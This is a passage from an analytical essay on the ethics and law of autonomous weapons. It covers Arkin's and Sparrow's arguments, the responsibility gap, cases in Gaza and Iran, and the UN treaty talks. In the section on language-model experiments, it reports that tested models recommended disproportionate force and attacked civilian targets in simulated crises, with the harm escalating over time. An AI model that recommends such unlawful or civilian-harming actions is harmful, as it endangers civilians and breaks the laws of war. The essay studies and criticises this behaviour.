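*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that increasingly autonomous systems have been widely used in the war in Ukraine. On many of the drones, however, a pilot picks the target and the software only steers the final approach, so a high hit rate would show that the software steers accurately, not that it can identify targets. The war also complicates Sparrow's concession about vehicles. Because of shortages, both armies have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults. A machine that recognises only tanks will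 overlook these vehicles, and one that attacks vans will sometimes hit civilians or the wounded.

Lavender, the best-known system used in Gaza, advised people. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds checking each target the program suggested before approving it, although they knew it was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and described the system as a database for analysts. If the report is accurate, it shows how little a hurried human check may add. But the 10% error rate is for a list of suspects, so it can't be applied to a weapon that observes a target before firing.

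The same caution applies to the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. American forces were using Maven, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists among the Pentagon's decision-support systems. Newsweek reported in November that officials had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If old intelligence was the cause, a governor working from the same data might also have approved the strike, because its rule against attacking schools works only if the robot's data identify the building as a school.

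### Experiments with language models

Recent experiments have tested how well large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, apply the laws of war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 written scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945 and asked them to recommend a course of action. Military lawyers wrote checklists for each legal principle, and three AI models used them to mark the answers by majority vote. The table shows how often the recommendations complied with the law.

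| Type of model | Compliance with IHL |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models (3) | 85.0% to 92.0% |
| Large open models (3) | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Small models that can run on a laptop (3) | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result but still failed one in every 12 or 13 legal tests. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The models that identified more of the relevant legal constraints also complied more often, which suggests that most violations came from failures to recognize that a rule applied. The small models matter most for weapons, since a drone that loses its radio link has to rely on the model it carries. They took about 30 seconds per decision, and when the researchers compressed one to save memory, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

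All three AI judges were also among the models tested, which may have affected the scores. The scenarios, like Arkin's simulations, also supplied the facts, so a model could read that a building was a hospital, for example, and did not have to recognise it from the air. *WARBENCH* therefore measures how well models apply rules, the part of the task that the governor handles with fixed logic.

Drinkall tested strategy instead. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to bombing a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. These models are now old, and playing a country's leader in a war game is very different from controlling a weapon with a narrow mission. The results still bear on premise 3, because they show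 that a machine without emotions can evidently become more destructive as a conflict goes on. The average civilian toll that Drinkall assigned to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Fear and fatigue can't explain this rise, but the models learned from human writing and may have reproduced the way people describe wars escalating.

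### What a fair test would need

To test premise 4 directly, researchers would have to give robots and soldiers the same missions and rules of engagement, and count unlawful attacks per decision to fire. They would also have to count the lawful targets each side failed to stop, because a robot that never fired would otherwise get a perfect score. A third group, soldiers operating the same robots by remote control, would also be useful. They would have the robots' sensors and be in no danger, so if they did as well as the autonomous robots, the benefit would come from removing people from danger and not from letting the machine choose.

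The number of trials needed depends on how rare the errors are. If a robot attacks unlawfully in one engagement out of 1,000, its chance of getting through *n* independent engagements without an error is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. Testers therefore need about 3,000 engagements without an error to be 95% confident that the robot's error rate is below one in 1,000, or about 4,700 if it makes one error. The human error rate determines how many engagements the comparison requires. If soldiers were known to attack unlawfully once in 100 engagements, about 300 engagements without an error would show that the robot was better, but the surveys of troops in Iraq provide no such figure.

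Meeting the standard may not satisfy the public either. In an online survey that Arkin's laboratory ran for the Army project, 66% of respondents wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers.

Independent tests are also hard to design. Running 3,000 slight variations on one village street mostly tests performance on that street. Robots running the same software share its faults, so an error that looks rare in testing could occur across a whole fleet on the same day if the enemy adopts a new uniform or vehicle.

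Nobody can run thousands of live engagements for research, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulators and exercises, which distort the comparison in both directions. Soldiers in a simulator know that nobody will kill them, so they will probably behave better than they would in battle. Robots in a simulator don't face an enemy who has studied them and is trying to make them fire at the wrong people. Testers could reduce the second distortion by hiring a team to deceive the robot, but they would have to repeat the exercise whenever a real enemy found a new trick.

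## Whether killing fewer civilians would justify autonomous weapons

Arkin thinks that armies might have a duty to use autonomous robots if engineers solved the problems of recognition and judgement and the robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do on the same missions. Many of his critics would still object, for reasons that have little to do with the robots' accuracy.

### Two civilians instead of three

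Sparrow accepted that robots might meet Arkin's better-than-human standard at sea or against tanks, but argued that it may be the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying others typically kill three. Sparrow wrote that we can reasonably expect full compliance from soldiers, even if they seldom achieve it. If we can't expect that of a machine, only someone who thinks the number of civilian deaths is all that matters can defend sending it into battle. That position is a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes count, and Sparrow considered it controversial in the ethics of war.

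His example works well for judging the soldier, but less well for a commander choosing between forces. In an operation against 1,000 combatants, a unit with the worse record would kill about 300 civilians and a unit with the better record about 200. The commander should send the better unit, although its record excuses none of the 200 deaths. Someone who thinks killing civilians is wrong in itself can agree, so preferring the less harmful force does not depend on consequentialism. A similar rule in IHL requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm to civilians.

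This defence of Arkin works only if the commander has no better option. If soldiers operating robots by remote control would kill 100 civilians, or if the attack could wait, killing fewer civilians than the average infantry unit does not justify using the autonomous weapon. The duty to minimise harm also adds to the other rules rather than replacing them. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants remains unlawful in a crowded town, even if the undisciplined troops it replaces would kill more people there.

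Most respondents to a survey by Arkin's own laboratory wanted robots held to higher standards than soldiers. Moshkina and Arkin reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* that 32% wanted the same standards and 2% wanted lower ones. Support for higher standards ranged from 58% among respondents with military experience to 70% among the general public. Respondents who chose "the same" may still have been asking for more than Arkin does, because armies officially hold soldiers to the law rather than to the average soldier's conduct. The survey closed in October 2007. Its 430 respondents were volunteers, and 54% had experience in robotics research, so the percentages do not represent any country's population.

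Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to the wishes of the civilians at risk. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams, who argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on al-Qaeda to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow replied that such consent is close to coerced, because the attackers offer villagers a choice between two dangers in a war the villagers may have had no part in causing. He is right that their preference cannot justify the attack. But if an attack is going to happen anyway, their preference seems a good reason to use the weapon they fear less. Sparrow would say that the real reason is the lower death toll, which brings the argument back to Arkin's original comparison.

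### Respect for the people killed

A robot that never harmed a civilian would still kill enemy soldiers, and the argument from respect, or dignity, applies to them too. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in a 2013 report whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives overall. Peter Asaro has argued that a killing can be legitimate only if a human being has considered it and decided on it. Sparrow built a more detailed version from the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel:

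1. Even in war, attackers must treat the people they attack as persons.
2. This requires someone to acknowledge what makes those people legitimate targets, such as being combatants.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody does this.
4. Using the weapon is therefore wrong, however accurate it is.

Sparrow himself doubted the claim that nobody does this. It treats the robot as the killer, but if the robot is a tool, the killer is the officer who launches it. That officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, so its victim may not yet be determined when soldiers lay it.

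He therefore relied on a weaker version, in which social convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. Sparrow cited a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill people, which he took to mean that most people think such a robot treats its targets "like vermin". He thought this feeling was strong enough to justify a treaty, but admitted that relying on it made the case much weaker than critics might prefer.

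In a reply in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) called the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They argued that if an officer who fires a cruise missile shows its victims no more respect than one who launches a robot, lack of respect cannot be a reason to ban only the robot. They added that where sending soldiers is permissible and robots would kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is consistent with respect as people ordinarily understand it.

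Sparrow answered in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), which begins with the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He criticized the usual explanations of this idea. Armies can use even anti-personnel mines without endangering civilians, for example by laying them in marked and fenced ground around a base. Permitted weapons also cause so much suffering that it is hard to say the forbidden ones are always crueller. These objections give him reason to propose an explanation based on respect, but they also help his opponents by suggesting that the line between forbidden and permitted weapons is partly arbitrary.

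A convention can last even if it is somewhat arbitrary. In his first paper, Sparrow pointed out that many people considered chemical weapons legitimate until long argument changed their minds. Opinion could turn against autonomous weapons in the same way, but it could also become more accepting. Some of the hostility may come from fear of accidents rather than a sense of disrespect. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 67% of respondents called the risk to civilians a significant concern, and this worry might fade if accidents became rare.

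Respecting the convention is also hard to justify if it means that more civilians die. If desecrating a corpse were the only way to save a family, few people would let the family die. If autonomous weapons really did spare civilians, a ban would likewise need a better justification than the contempt that using them expresses towards enemy soldiers. A follower of Nagel might still refuse to use them, as many people refuse to permit torture even to save lives. But that refusal depends on the stricter version of the argument, which fails if the officer, and not the robot, does the killing.

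### Who answers for an unlawful killing

When a soldier murders a civilian, a court can try the soldier. Heather Roff and others have warned that autonomous weapons would create a "responsibility gap". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the unlawful killings that result.
2. A court cannot meaningfully punish a robot.
3. The commander and the designers cannot foresee what a sufficiently complex robot will do, so it would be unjust to blame them.
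4. Armies may therefore not use such robots.

Arkin answers that a human always remains responsible. His laboratory's design included a "responsibility advisor", a program that requires an operator to accept responsibility explicitly before a mission. He also holds researchers partly responsible, and told them in 2015 that turning down military money would not absolve them. Sparrow, who had earlier defended the argument about the responsibility gap, later suspected that it depends on a demanding idea of autonomy. He thought that some of the weapons then in development would have no agency and would simply carry out the intentions of the people who ordered their use.

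Naming a responsible person in advance guarantees that somebody has to explain a killing, but it does not make that person guilty. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only for intentional or reckless acts. A commander who sends a well-tested robot on a lawful mission and later learns that it mistook a family for fighters may have committed no such act. The same is true of an officer whose guided bomb malfunctions. In these cases the state may owe compensation even though nobody goes to prison.

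The gap therefore exists already, and autonomous weapons would widen it. If robots killed unlawfully less often than soldiers do, there would be fewer unlawful deaths, but a larger share of them would have no culprit. How much this matters depends on how often courts punish soldiers now. Lieutenant Calley was the only man convicted over the My Lai massacre, and he served about three years, mostly under house arrest.

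In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 89% of respondents would hold a soldier significantly responsible for a lethal mistake by a robot under the soldier's control. If the robot were autonomous, 77% would blame senior military authorities, 71% the designer, 58% politicians and 41% the robot itself. Convicting anyone may be hard when so many parties share the blame, since each can point to another. A law that made the state liable for every unlawful death its robots caused would solve part of the problem, because the victims' families would not have to prove anyone's guilt.

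### More wars and more weapons

Arkin's standard leaves out how often armies fight, which also affects the total number of deaths. Suppose that soldiers kill 0.10 civilians per engagement, or one in every ten engagements, and that robots halve this. Suppose also that having robots leads armies to fight three times as often:

- Soldiers: 1,000 engagements × 0.10 = 100 civilian deaths
- Robots: 3,000 engagements × 0.05 = 150 civilian deaths

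In a hypothetical war, robots could kill fewer civilians per engagement than soldiers would, yet cause 50 more civilian deaths overall because armies fought more often. If robots halved the number of civilians killed per engagement, the total would fall only if the number of engagements less than doubled. If they cut it to a tenth, armies could fight up to ten times as often without raising the total. These numbers are invented, and the actual total could rise or fall.

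Autonomous weapons may lead to more fighting. Sparrow argued that governments will go to war more readily if their own troops are not being killed, and that they will use unmanned weapons more aggressively in peacetime. In Moshkina and Arkin's survey, 69% of respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start and only 5% thought they would make them harder to start, though these opinions are not evidence of how governments behave.

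Sparrow added that the worry applies equally to drones with human pilots on the ground. But his account of why armies want autonomy suggests that autonomy would add to the worry. Remotely piloted aircraft need so much satellite capacity that an army can fly only a limited number at once, and autonomous aircraft would largely avoid that limit. More engagements can also save civilians, however, since a country that fights off an invasion may protect people whom the occupiers would have killed. The calculation above leaves those people out.

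Weapons also spread to people who have no interest in following the law. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he had come to see the focus on accidental targeting, such as a robot shooting children who are playing with toy guns, as a "strategic mistake". He is more afraid of deliberate massacres, because a small group could launch thousands of weapons that need no individual operators. Better recognition software would protect the children with toy guns, but it would make massacres a greater danger, because software that reliably recognizes a kind of person can be used to target them as well as to spare them.

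Arkin has treated the lower threshold for war as a problem with any technology that gives one side an advantage, not with robots in particular. This is a fair point, but the extra deaths would still count even if other weapons had similar effects. His limits on use offer a more practical answer, because if robots fight only alongside soldiers, a government that goes to war still puts its own people at risk. But governments would have to give up the main attraction of the robots, and terrorists would ignore the limits. Arkin himself warned fellow researchers in 2015 that "someone somewhere someday" would put any valuable work of theirs into a military system.

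### Moratorium, ban or regulation

Arkin's policy proposal is more cautious than his argument might suggest. In 2015 he supported a moratorium on developing and deploying autonomous weapons until states had agreed on definitions and researchers had found out whether the weapons could achieve the humanitarian benefit. Armies could then introduce them gradually under regulation if the benefit was achievable, and he was "not averse to a ban" if it was not. He set no deadline and no test for deciding that the benefit was unachievable, so it is hard to say what would persuade him to support a ban.

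Arkin also welcomed other technical approaches, such as software that gives human soldiers ethical advice. It could prevent some civilian deaths by warning a soldier against an unlawful attack, although a frightened soldier could ignore the warning. Because a person would still choose every target, it would avoid most of the objections about respect and responsibility.

Supporters of a ban do not want to wait for the research. Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban in *Making the Case* (2016) and warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Sparrow also favoured a treaty, even though nobody had yet seen the weapons in action, because he objected to their use rather than their effects. For those who mainly fear the effects, the choice depends on which mistake would be harder to correct.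 A premature ban could prevent research that might have saved lives, though states could later lift it. If armies come to rely on the weapons first, a ban may no longer be possible.

A ban could cover only some autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted to prohibit those that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* focuses on proliferation and proposes safeguards against copying the software, restrictions on transfers of sophisticated hardware, and criminal penalties for those who help the weapons spread, including financiers. These rules could operate alongside a ban. They would slow the spread of advanced systems but could not stop people from building basic ones.

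Arkin and some of his opponents agreed on some policies in *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), which he wrote with Russell, Paul Scharre, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh and others. They proposed a five-year, renewable moratorium on autonomous weapons that attack people, with exemptions for weapons aimed at vehicles and equipment and for research into reducing civilian harm. They also called for measures to prevent accidental escalation and to keep the weapons from criminals and terrorists.

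Both sides made concessions. Russell and Walsh, who had campaigned for a ban, accepted a temporary measure and acknowledged that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war. Arkin agreed to suspend weapons for room clearing and countersniper work, two of the three missions he had recommended in 2015. The exemption for vehicles fits the evidence on what machines can recognise, but the argument from respect still applies because tanks have crews.

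States have not adopted the proposal. They have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that a group of government experts had produced a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed to begin negotiations at a conference in Geneva in November. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries support binding rules and about a dozen oppose them.

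The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, without saying that it would be legally binding, and to have experts report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

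Countries that want a ban could negotiate one among themselves, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Such a treaty could still strengthen the convention that Sparrow's argument relies on, by making the weapons more shameful to use.

Arkin's moratorium would face the same opposition as a ban, since it would also stop the major powers from deploying the weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and the Geneva decision does not require the Pentagon to show that its weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.
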